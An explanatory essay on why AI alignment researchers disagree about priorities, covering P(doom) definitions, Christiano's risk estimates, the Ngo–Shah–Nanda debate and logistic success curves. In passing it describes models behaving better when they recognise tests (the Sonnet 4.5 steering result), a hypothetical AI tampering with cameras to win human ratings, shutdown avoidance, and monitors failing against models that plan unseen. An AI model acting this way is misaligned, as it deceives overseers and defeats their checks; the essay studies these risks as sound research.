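# Risk estimates, research methods and disagreement over AI alignment priorities

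## What alignment researchers disagree about

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, though several narrower definitions compete with this one. In the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) note that authors use such terms to mean different things. Their own definition covers behaviour, goals and values, but they say the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. They distinguish alignment from control, which they define as monitoring a system once it exists and intervening where necessary. Arguments about research priorities usually cover both.

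Researchers who agree that alignment is a serious problem still disagree about which work is worth doing. Some of these disagreements are only about which area the next few researchers should join. In more serious ones, a researcher may doubt that an entire field their colleagues work in does any good on balance. These arguments are slow to resolve because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so nobody can test a technique on them.

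### The main families of research

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, reasoning and agency are. A typical question is how an agent can reason about a world it is part of.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. They study the many numbers that a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer.

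Researchers working on oversight and monitoring study how people can supervise models, including on tasks where people cannot easily check the answer. Some proposals have weaker models supervise stronger ones, while others have a monitor read the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts.

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, has separate entries for tests of general capability, autonomy, knowledge useful for weapons and a model's awareness of its own situation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on such tests when deciding whether to release models, even though models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

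Governance covers the rules and institutions around AI, such as legislation, standards, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and agreements between companies or states. Casper and Mindermann's list of priorities is limited to technical work, so it leaves out policy research. Someone choosing a career has to compare the two, because time spent on policy is not available for technical work such as interpretability.

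### P(doom) and the quantities that share the name

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Estimates range from effectively zero, by the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). There is no standard way to calculate it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each estimate reflects one person's judgement about when advanced AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, how well governance will work and how things might fail.

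Alignment difficulty, the amount of work it would take to align very capable AI, is only one factor in a risk estimate. Someone could think the work is easy but expect developers to skip it.

People who estimate the risk of existential catastrophe also define the event differently. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes four broad ways to define the term. The simplest equates it with human extinction. The other three also include similarly bad outcomes without extinction, for example by defining catastrophe in terms of how much value the future loses. Permanent loss of control over AI does not fit neatly into either kind of definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It adds that extinction will not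 always follow, even when regaining control is impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared published definitions and found no common one.

Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* gives an example of how far apart readings of "doom" can be. One person means that everyone dies. Another means that humanity misses 99.99% of the value the future could have held, on a total utilitarian view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. In the second case, every person who is born might still have a very good life. The two people could give the same probability, but Barnard argues that the two outcomes plausibly need different interventions. There is also no agreed threshold for doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers for the mildest outcome they would still count as doom, and the options included an AI that keeps about a thousand humans alive in a space station forever.

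Risk estimates also differ in the dates and conditions they specify. *Stop talking about p(doom)* distinguishes the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years from the chance within 80 to 200 years, and both of these from the chance of death shortly after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people) or after superintelligence. A commenter there points out that someone who thinks current language models will never become AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to align, may give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

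If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, the relation is simple:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2100)

Suppose one researcher puts the probability of AGI this century at 90% and the probability that it goes badly if it arrives at 20%, while another puts them at 30% and 60%. Both arrive at an overall risk of 18%, but we can infer little from that shared figure about what either would want to fund.

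The last condition is how much effort goes into reducing the risk. Some people estimate the risk given what developers, governments and researchers are likely to do about it, while others assume that nobody does anything. Paul Christiano, who formerly led language-model alignment at OpenAI, gave figures in 2023 that show how much the choice of conditions changes the estimate. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

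| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| AI systems that humans build take over (part of the 22%) | 15% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| AI systems that humans build take over, if nobody tries to prevent it | about 50% |

The 46% is the sum of 22 points for takeover, 9 for extinction by other routes, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for other lasting mistakes made while technology changes very fast. Christiano warned that his numbers change from day to day and are precise to only about half a significant figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nonetheless reports a single value for him, about 50%, which fits the fourth row but is misleading for the first. At the other end of the range, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone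 Dies* gives 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone and about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI. The 50% figure is about nineteen times the 2.6%, but Christiano's 22% for takeover, which is much closer to the same event, is only eight to nine times as high. The disagreement is real, but more than half of the apparent ratio came from comparing different outcomes.

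For anyone choosing research, the gap between 15% and 50% in the table may matter more than either number, since it is a rough estimate of what effort can achieve. Christiano himself doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent situation, because firms have commercial reasons to make their products behave well. When a reader put the risk at over 95% if governance is absent or mostly ineffective, Christiano compared that figure with his own 50% and saw a real disagreement. The reader then explained that the 95% applied if whatever measures people try turn out to be insufficient, whereas Christiano's 50% applied if they do not try.

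### Research method

In this debate, a research method is a view of how researchers make and recognise progress. Three questions show how these views differ.

Interpretability researchers disagree about what counts as progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describes moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models. The team now measures its progress by empirical feedback on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the problem it cares about. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* accepts that such work can be useful but argues that usefulness is not the same as understanding. A technique can improve a score without anyone knowing why it works, and whether that counts as progress depends on the researcher's standard.

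Alignment researchers differ in how they identify problems. Those who put theory first derive problems by argument, often before any system shows them. One example is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An agent that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists this among what it calls the orthodox problems, which it describes as the core challenges or assumptions of one particular view of the field. Researchers who put experiments first begin with failures in existing models. For example, some models can tell when they are being tested, which Casper and Mindermann call a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Both approaches can lead to the same problem, but they produce different lists of what is urgent.

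Alignment researchers disagree about whether success must be recognisable in advance. An aircraft maker can fly a prototype, but alignment researchers can test only on weaker models, and some believe that a first failure with a much more capable system would leave no chance to try again. Views range from thinking that a technique's success on today's models is good reason to expect it to work later, to thinking that it is no reason at all, with most researchers somewhere in between. Those closer to the second view want an argument, made beforehand, for why a technique must work. Richard Ngo, who has argued over this with Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, calls work "science-type" if it could provide such an argument and reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and "engineering-type" if it makes models safer incrementally without first gaining that understanding.

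Researchers who agree on one of the three questions tend to agree on the others, but no answer requires another. For example, a researcher can take a problem from theory and study it through experiments on a small model.

A research agenda is something narrower, a line of work with its own problem, techniques and account of how success would reduce risk. People working on the same agenda can still favour opposed methods. In interpretability, for example, some researchers have the ambitious aim of fully explaining how a network produces its behaviour. Others take a pragmatic approach, using lighter tools, such as probes that read information out of a model's internal states, to detect a hidden goal or some other specific danger. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability separately and estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on it. Nanda, one of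 the founding figures of mechanistic interpretability, has stayed in the field but changed his view of how to do it. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead.

The label "interpretability" therefore does not identify which method a researcher uses or which part of the field a critic would not fund. Research agendas can also rest on assumptions about the risk. The review's entry on steering, which means adjusting a language model's internal representations while it runs, lists among its assumptions that language models "don't seem very dangerous" and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. A critic of steering research might object to its method or might think those assumptions too optimistic.

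### What it means for a factor to drive disagreement

Saying that a factor drives disagreement means that the disagreement would shrink if the factor stopped varying. To test this for risk estimates, we can imagine that everyone in the field adopted the same probability of catastrophe, for the same event, date and conditions, but kept their other beliefs. If very little disagreement about priorities remained, the differences in probability were responsible for most of it. We can test research methods in the same way, by imagining that everyone adopted the same method but kept their original probabilities.

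Agreement on risk or on method can either reduce or increase disagreement about priorities, depending on which view researchers come to share. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, half hold a high estimate of the risk and half a low one, and within each half, 25 trust theory and 25 trust experiments. Researchers put agent foundations first only if they both hold the high estimate and trust theory; everyone else puts evaluations first. Agent foundations then has 25 supporters and evaluations 75, and two researchers picked at random disagree about 38% of the time. If everyone held the low estimate, the disagreement would vanish. If everyone held the high estimate, it would grow to about half of all pairs, because the 25 theorists who had held the low estimate would switch to agent foundations. Likewise, the disagreement would vanish if everyone trusted experiments and grow to about half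 of all pairs if everyone trusted theory. Both factors matter in this example, and there is no sensible way to assign each a percentage of the disagreement.

In practice, unlike in the example, researchers' risk estimates and methods are probably also related. A researcher who believes that only a principled understanding of intelligence will make AI safe, and who sees little such understanding, has reason to hold a high P(doom). The estimate can also influence the method. Someone already convinced that the first serious failure will be unrecoverable has reason to distrust methods that learn from failure. A third factor, such as early training in mathematics or a particular picture of how AI goes wrong, may produce both. If method shapes the estimate, holding the estimates fixed while changing the method, as the exercise does, hides part of the method's effect. Even a strong correlation between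 the two is consistent with all three explanations.

There are four proposed explanations for why alignment researchers favour different work. The first is that they assign different probabilities to catastrophe. The second is that they trust different research methods, and would still disagree if their probabilities matched. The third is that they have different threat models, meaning specific accounts of how AI would cause a catastrophe. On this view, someone who fears a sudden takeover will want different research from someone who fears a slow loss of human influence, even if they agree on probabilities and methods. The fourth is that a researcher's temperament, training, employer and community shape both the estimates they find believable and the methods they find respectable.

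## The view that research method decides priorities

If research method decides priorities, two people with similar estimates of the risk should still want different work done, and each should be able to defend the choice without relying on the estimate. An argument from December 2025 comes close to this. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had published a post explaining its turn to pragmatic work. In the comments, Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the team's reasoning, and Rohin Shah replied.

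### What the team proposed

The team asks researchers to begin with a theory of change, an account of how their work would help the arrival of AGI go well. Researchers then pick a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal that would matter for future systems, and a proxy task on which they can measure progress with today's models. They try the simplest techniques first and develop complicated ones only when the simple ones fail. Researchers who prefer to explore can do so for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks). After that, they should find a task that confirms what they think they have learned, and usually move on if they can't.

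The main example in Google DeepMind's post comes from Anthropic. Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%. The technique was useful even though the team's understanding of the model's internal activity was very incomplete. However, the subtracted direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it caused some of the behaviour it seemed to uncover. Nanda's team thinks this is unlikely, but a fuller understanding of the model would help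 to rule it out.

Nanda's team also lists the beliefs its approach depends on, and they do not include a probability of catastrophe. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it considers AGI in two to five years likely enough to favour work that would be useful by then. But it says short feedback loops would matter even if AGI were 20 years away, and that it would work in roughly the same way if it had other goals. It also believes that research with feedback makes faster progress for the same effort, a belief someone could accept or reject at any level of P(doom).

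### Discoveries that nobody planned

Ngo is sceptical of choosing research by its theory of change, its expected impact or its chance of paying off within ten years. He expects this kind of reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which he thinks often come from open-ended curiosity. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before either had a theory, trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world and considering only plans that would work within a decade.

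Ngo had already used similar examples in *Defining alignment research* (2024). He pointed out that physicists who studied the motions of the stars arrived at laws that govern objects on Earth, and that Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all life. It was hard to say at the outset even which fields this research would affect. Another commenter under the DeepMind post quoted Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who finds it hard to see how anyone trying to calculate impact would have recommended that David Hume write *A Treatise of Human Nature*.

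Interpretability has also produced some unplanned benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives several examples. The discovery of induction heads, which are components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, led to better state space models, a different type of network. The discovery of register tokens improved image-recognition networks. These examples support the claim that understanding brings unexpected benefits, but both of these discoveries improved performance, so they don't show that unplanned discoveries tend to make AI safer.

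Vaintrob makes the argument about alignment specifically in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*. Nobody knows what researchers will understand about AI in a few years, or how that knowledge will fit with the governments and companies that exist by then. He therefore thinks researchers should concentrate on understanding more, rather than try to write a complete plan from today's experiments to a good outcome.

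We remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded. To use them as evidence, we would need to know how many equally curious people found nothing, and how long the successful ones took. Nanda's team concedes that basic science may produce the most important insights and that some fraction of the field should pursue it. Its claim is about the next researcher to join. The team expects the field to have too much curiosity-driven work already, because many researchers enjoy it most. It thinks working out which ideas are great is harder than persevering with one.

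Some of the evidence in Google DeepMind's post supports Ngo's position. The Sonnet 4.5 result began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. Another project Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and only later produced anything measurable. Nanda's team says this project might have made no progress if the researchers had started from proxy tasks. It attributes Lindsey's success to unusually good taste and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. Still, these explorations lasted only weeks or months and ended in results that others could check. They support loosening the two-week limit, but provide little evidence about research with no foreseeable use.

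One commenter raised a different objection, that curiosity was also a main driver of AI progress and so helped to create the danger. Ngo replied that AI researchers spent the field's first few decades trying to understand cognition, and that the rise of deep learning put that effort on hold in favour of goals that are easier to measure. He admitted that this answer wasn't fully satisfactory, since it is easy to fit such a story to events afterwards.

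### Politics, engineering and science

Most of Ngo's first comment was about the wider field, and he later clarified that he considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than his main targets. He complained that large parts of AI safety had become "marginalist" and no longer even aimed to solve misalignment. When Shah objected, Ngo said he had used the word for two different complaints, and he then distinguished three kinds of work.

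The first kind is useful mainly in politics. People who do it no longer try to make models more aligned, and hope instead to influence politicians or the leaders of AI companies. Ngo's examples include the evaluations that Beth Barnes of METR works on, demonstrations of frightening behaviour, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and bills such as California's SB 1047. He also listed the scenarios by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who was surprised to be included. Kokotajlo said that forecasting cannot sensibly be called marginalist, and that his group's plans try to solve approximately all the problems. Ngo regretted using the word "marginalist", but he still calls political work ambitious only if it attempts to change the political system itself.

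Engineering-type work tries to make models more aligned. Shah had named several lines of research that he thought could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, including monitoring a model's written reasoning, using AI to help people supervise AI, and AI control. Ngo classed almost all of them as engineering-type work. He thought most could be done more scientifically, but that people mostly weren't doing so.

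Ngo wants more science-type work, which is marked by insight into intelligence and by success that we can recognise in advance. He said that he used not to care about the second mark but had changed his mind. To see what it adds, suppose a monitor catches every harmful plan that today's models write down. A more capable model might plan without writing anything, and we might find out only after we had relied on the monitor. With a good theory of how networks form goals, we could know beforehand when the monitor would fail. Shah accepted that the work on his list might prevent a catastrophe without anyone being able to know in advance that it would, but he didn't think this was a reason to doubt that it helps.

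By these standards, ambitious interpretability is science-type work. Ngo said that pragmatic interpretability is nominally engineering but may in practice become mostly political. For example, a project to stop models behaving differently when tested could help to fix misaligned models, or it could end up producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes how researchers could lose sight of the scientific aim. A team that judges each technique against simpler baselines keeps the techniques that beat them, whether or not those techniques explain anything.

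Ngo says that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are roughly the only parts of AI safety that seem "robustly good" to him. He is unsure whether evaluations, almost all governance work, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers) do good, do harm or have no net effect. He argues that when engineering-type work does reduce risk, we will have been lucky in an important way, and that trying to get lucky can easily do harm.

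### Ngo's 2024 definition of alignment research

*Defining alignment research* already contained much of this position. In it, Ngo argued that we can't reliably classify research by its effects, because the same work often makes models both safer and more capable. RLHF makes language models more obedient, but it also makes them better at carrying out tasks coherently. Methods for catching a model's mistakes will probably also help developers produce better training data. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. He therefore proposed judging research by how people do it, and defended two criteria.

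Most machine learning research tries to improve average performance, whereas alignment researchers focus on the worst case. They mainly want to prevent rare but serious misbehaviour, especially when a model predicts that it won't be detected. Ngo compares this to computer security, which takes different skills from ordinary software engineering and usually gets neglected unless it is a team's main priority.

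The other is a scientific approach, by which he means trying to understand how networks work, and in particular how they think. He draws on the history of psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviourists held that scientists could study only behaviour, not internal mental states. They struggled to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before, and psychologists eventually studied thought and behaviour together. Ngo believes machine learning is at a similar stage. When a model behaves consistently across many tasks, it becomes hard to predict what it will do next without knowing what is going on inside it.

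He combined the two criteria in a table, with central examples of each type of research.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling up models | RLHF | Robustness to deliberate attacks |
| Science of behaviour | Science of optimisation | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

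Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right of the table and capabilities research as work near the top left, with a spectrum between them. The two fields he later called robustly good are in the two rightmost columns of the bottom row. He rates AI control more favorably in the table than in his 2025 comments, classing it as a kind of science and giving it the highest rating for worst-case focus. This may be because the table describes a topic at its best, while the comments describe how people were actually working on it.

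The definition also shows why "robustly good" can't mean free of side effects. Ngo's list of alignment research that might advance capabilities includes interpretability, which could help people extract more capable behaviour from models, and agent foundations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the agent foundations work took place, kept some of it secret because it might advance capabilities. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, his running notes, he worries that a well-funded organisation called Resolution will produce a lot of capabilities progress through its plan to automate alignment research. Since both the work he trusts and the work he doubts could speed up AI, he must distinguish them by how much he expects each to teach us.

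### Christiano's worst-case method

Paul Christiano described a related way of working in 2021. He alternates between proposing a method for training an AI system and looking for a plausible story in which the system deliberately deceives people and resists correction, or in which the method costs too much to compete with less careful ones. A story counts if it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world, even if he doubts that it will happen.

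For example, suppose an AI system observes the world through cameras and predicts what they would show if it carried out various plans. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans that will get high ratings. In Christiano's story, the system comes to understand the world better than the people rating it. It finds a plan to tamper with the cameras, and people rate the fake footage higher than footage of any real future. He thought this was likely eventually but far from certain, which was enough for him to reject the method and look for another. The next proposal gives the raters AI assistants, who point out consequences they have missed. He then repeats the process by looking for something the system could know that no assistant could explain.

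Christiano's reasons for working this way hold even if the worst case is unlikely. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. He can use very simple imaginary systems, because the method should work for those too. A method that passes this test should keep working whatever future AI turns out to be like. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story.

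His view of the overall risk at the time was moderate. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that alignment succeeds. He thought that complete failure would lose nearly all of the future's value. These figures are consistent with a 10–20% chance of complete failure, but also with many combinations of partial failures.

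Christiano therefore combined a very strict standard for his own research with a fairly low estimate of the risk. But he didn't share Ngo's doubts about engineering. He gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experimental work mattered. He wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel, and expected applied work eventually to receive orders of magnitude more effort than theory. Ngo also mentions in his definition that Christiano has defended research on RLHF. A researcher can use worst-case reasoning to choose problems without thinking that everyone who works differently is relying on luck.

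### Why Ngo's own estimate matters

Someone who thinks everyone will die unless we understand intelligence from first principles has an obvious reason to reject incremental work. Shah at first took this to be Ngo's position, but Ngo said it wasn't, and that he puts P(doom) below 50%. His reason for rejecting engineering-type work therefore can't be that we are almost certainly doomed without a breakthrough. This makes him the most useful single case for the view that method decides priorities.

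Ngo also named Kokotajlo as someone with the opposite combination. He believes Kokotajlo has a P(doom) above 50% but expects some limited changes to matter a great deal. According to Ngo, Kokotajlo has said that replacing the chief executive of a particular AI company could change his P(doom) by more than ten percentage points. If Ngo describes both people correctly, the one with the higher estimate has more faith in working within the existing situation.

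Ngo's example shows that a person can hold both positions, which is much weaker than showing that method explains most disagreement in the field. Ngo himself called his combination of views rare, and Kokotajlo was the only person he could think of with the reverse. Shah thinks that Ngo's two positions fit badly together. "Below 50%" is also vague, since it could mean 5% or 45%, and 45% is about twice Christiano's 2023 figure for AI takeover.

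### The case for incremental work

Shah's main reply was that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that people should generally favour such work if they think it could be enough. He also pointed out that Ngo's category of engineering covers a great deal of what most people would call science, including much academic research. We should therefore not read Ngo as making a general case for science over tinkering.

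Shah accepted that incremental work might do harm, but said that this is true of almost any action, including donating to a charity that distributes malaria nets. He judged that overall the work substantially reduces expected risk. Another commenter in the thread, apparently Nanda, agreed with him. The commenter didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental approaches could greatly reduce risk, and that a massive paradigm change might achieve even more or might waste a lot of time.

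Nanda had already made a similar case about his own field. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability tools have deep flaws but still improve a portfolio of safeguards. The tools could justify the investment by helping with systems that transform society before superintelligence exists, even if they never help with superintelligence itself. On this view, a technique can be unreliable by itself as long as it fails in different situations from the other safeguards. Ngo's doubts are harder to answer if the safeguards share a weakness, for instance if a model that recognises tests can defeat several of them at once.

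### A claim about method or about risk?

One could suspect that "incremental work does not reliably help" is just a prediction about risk in other words. It is partly that. To say that work helps is to say that catastrophe is less likely if people do it than if they don't:

reduction in risk = P(catastrophe without the work) − P(catastrophe with the work)

But this difference isn't the same as P(doom). Suppose one researcher thinks engineering-type work lowers the risk from 40% to 30%, and another thinks the risk is 30% with or without it. If both expect the work to go ahead, both will report a P(doom) of 30%, but they will still disagree about whether to fund it. So even if Ngo's claim is a prediction, we can't infer it from his P(doom), and agreeing on P(doom) would not settle the argument.

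People who agree on the probabilities can also disagree over the word "reliably". Imagine a research programme with a 60% chance of lowering the risk by three percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by two. On average it lowers the risk by one point. Someone who goes by the average will support it, while someone who wants to avoid a serious chance of doing harm may not. Shah wondered whether this was the real difference between him and Ngo, and called it a disagreement about decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Ngo replied that he was more willing than Shah to look at a broad group of people doing incremental work and claim that they won't reliably improve things. Shah said he would give almost any part of AI safety at least a 10% chance of making things worse, so he was still unsure what Ngo's position was.

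Taken as a prediction, Ngo's claim rests mainly on an argument about method. He argues that we can't work out a model's motives from its behaviour, so techniques developed by watching behaviour may stop working when models become more capable. The Sonnet 4.5 tests provide some evidence for each side. Anthropic's behavioural tests stopped working as models improved, which is the kind of failure Ngo would expect. But as Nanda and Shah would expect, researchers then partly repaired the tests with a simple technique, despite a very incomplete understanding. We don't yet know whether such repairs will keep working on models that are much better at hiding their motives.

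Ngo's prediction also depends on how hard alignment is. He wrote in *Defining alignment research* that the harder people think the problem is, the more likely they are to consider most existing research useless or harmful. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, incremental techniques may be enough and knowing in advance will matter less. This weakens the claim that method decides priorities independently of views about risk. Ngo can keep his P(doom) below 50% and still reject most incremental work, but he would find it much harder to reject that work if he thought alignment was easy.

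## The view that a risk estimate and a method go together

Even after Ngo had put his P(doom) below 50%, Shah maintained that someone who thinks engineering-type work is nearly useless will probably have a high P(doom). He was partly describing alignment researchers, but he was also making a claim about which beliefs are consistent with each other. He thought a person who rejects engineering-type work and still expects things to go well more often than not would need an unusual view of the situation.

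If Shah is right, a person's opinion of a method limits the risk estimates they could sensibly hold, and vice versa, so method and risk estimate are not separate explanations of why researchers disagree.

Ngo agrees that the two often go together. He thinks many readers of LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers debate, have a high P(doom) in large part because they share his intuition that incremental approaches don't reliably work. Their inference is reasonable, since most alignment work is incremental and people who think such work achieves little should expect the field to achieve little. Shah reasons in the other direction, from a moderate P(doom) to what it implies about the value of ordinary work, which depends on how effort turns into success.

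### The logistic success curve

Shah calls himself a strong believer in logistic success curves for complex situations. Let S be the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so that P(doom) is 1 − S. Let x be the amount of useful work people do and d the difficulty of the problem. The curve is then

S = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − d))

It is easier to see what this means in terms of odds. The odds of success are S/(1 − S), which is 4 to 1 when P(doom) is 20%. Rearranging the formula gives

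ln(S / (1 − S)) = x − d

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. Each unit of work adds the same amount to the log-odds, however good or bad the situation is. But the same step in log-odds is worth very different amounts of probability, because the slope of the curve is

dS/dx = S(1 − S)

| P(doom) | Slope, S(1 − S) | Gain in S from adding 0.1 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 points |
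| 20% | 0.16 | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 points |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 points |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the bottom of the curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a company that builds trading drones and has given no thought to security. A security expert puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1 against, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She says a project with a 15% chance would be worth trying to improve. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that chance to about 47%.

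Christiano has suggested a reason to expect this shape. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold, and our uncertainty about the quality the field will reach looks like a bell curve. More research moves the curve to the right. A small shift raises the probability of success a lot if the threshold is near the middle of the curve, but very little if it is far out in either tail.

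At any P(doom) between 20% and 80%, the curve's slope is at least 64% of its maximum, so a small improvement is worth a large part of the most it could be worth. Shah therefore expects that there are many ways to improve the situation and that engineering approaches should work. Someone who thinks small improvements are worth almost nothing has reason to think we are on a flat part of the curve, where either failure or success is almost certain. People who think success is almost certain have little reason to worry about alignment, so someone who is worried and thinks small improvements are worth almost nothing has reason to hold a high P(doom).

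Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had drawn a similar conclusion in *Success without dignity* (2023). He thought humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the alignment field stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. He didn't think the odds were so low that small efforts would barely change them, so "every little bit" of alignment research, security research, standards, monitoring and good relations with regulators helps. He contrasted this with the attitude that we are doomed without a miracle, which leads people to care only about buying time and supporting unusually brilliant researchers. He accepted that the safeguards would be full of holes, but pointed out that someone who sleeps under a torn bednet won't necessarily get malaria.

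However, the slope is only half of the calculation. For a small improvement,

gain in S ≈ S(1 − S) × change in log-odds

A moderate P(doom) makes the slope large, but it doesn't show how much a particular kind of work changes the log-odds. Ngo could accept the curve, place us in the middle of it, and still think that engineering-type work hardly changes the log-odds. Shah answers that complex situations usually offer many ways to improve them. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it isn't evidence about alignment, and Ngo has a specific reason to doubt it here, since techniques developed by watching behaviour may fail on more capable models.

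### Shah's exceptions

Shah listed some ways in which a person could consistently reject engineering and have a moderate P(doom).

One is to believe that the situation is either very easy or hopeless. Shah's example is a 70% chance that things are almost guaranteed to go well by default and a 30% chance that they are almost guaranteed to go badly. If "almost guaranteed" means 99%, P(doom) is 30.4%, and a single logistic curve has a slope of 0.21 at that point. But on this view we are at one end of the curve or the other, where the slope is about 0.01, so a small improvement is worth about a twentieth of what it would be at 30.4%.

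A person could also believe that people can barely tell which actions are improvements. Shah wondered whether Ngo might hold this view, which would fit Ngo's uncertainty about evaluations and RLHF. If each project is as likely to lower the log-odds by 0.1 as to raise them by 0.1, the expected gain is about zero wherever we are on the curve. But researchers who choose the right direction 60% of the time gain 0.02 on average, a fifth of what they would gain if they were always right.

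The remaining possibility is that we are far down the curve today but have a long time left, and somebody will do the necessary science in time. P(doom) already accounts for this future work, so it can be moderate even though engineering done today would achieve very little.

Shah called these views exotic and doubted that many people hold them. The view that alignment is either easy or hopeless does sound extreme at 99%, but a milder form is quite common. Anyone who is unsure how hard alignment is has to average over several curves, and the average is flatter than any one of them. For problems whose difficulty is very uncertain, the Global Priorities Project, a research project based in Oxford, proposed assuming that the difficulty is equally likely to fall within any doubling of resources. If the solution could lie anywhere across ten doublings of effort, each doubling adds ten percentage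 points to the chance of success, whether from 20% to 30% or from 80% to 90%. Under this assumption, a doubling adds no more when the chance of success is near the middle than when it is near either end, so P(doom) is a weaker guide to the value of extra work.

Under this assumption, the amount of work people have already done matters more. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* similarly suggested that, over some range, each doubling of effort reduces risk by a fixed percentage, and thought that 500 people would have a lot more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would. If we apply this to separate lines of research, doubling a field of twenty takes twenty more people, while doubling a field of 500 takes 500 more. Someone with a moderate P(doom) could then prefer an unpopular agenda to a popular one without thinking that the popular one is useless.

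### Small improvements don't change the ranking

Shah's argument connects P(doom) to the value of ordinary alignment work as a whole, but it doesn't show that P(doom) determines which agenda is best. Suppose one agenda adds 0.02 to the log-odds of success and another adds 0.01. At 50% doom, they raise the chance of success by about 0.5 and 0.25 percentage points. At 99% doom, they raise it by about 0.02 and 0.01 points. The gains are about 25 times smaller, but the first agenda is still worth twice as much as the second, because both gains are scaled by the same factor, S(1 − S), where S is the chance of success.

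The slope matters when someone compares alignment with another cause, such as preventing pandemics. A person whose risk estimate rises from 50% to 99% should think a small amount of alignment work has become 25 times less valuable, and might reasonably decide to do something else. But if they stay in the field and their view of what each agenda achieves hasn't changed, they have no reason to switch agendas.

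Christiano gave an example of how two people can value the same work differently. He supposed that his own risk estimate was 20% and Yudkowsky's was 99%, and that a major theoretical problem turned out to have a practical solution. Christiano's estimate might fall to 10%, which halves the risk, while Yudkowsky's might fall to 98%, which removes about a hundredth of it. In log-odds the two changes are about 0.8 and 0.7, so the two men would nearly agree on how much progress the solution represents. Christiano therefore thought people with very different estimates could communicate better if they measured progress in log-odds.

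Someone who puts the risk at 99% may also have a low opinion of particular agendas. Yudkowsky might think that RLHF adds nothing to the log-odds while Christiano thinks it adds something. This would change the ranking because of their views about RLHF, not because of their risk estimates.

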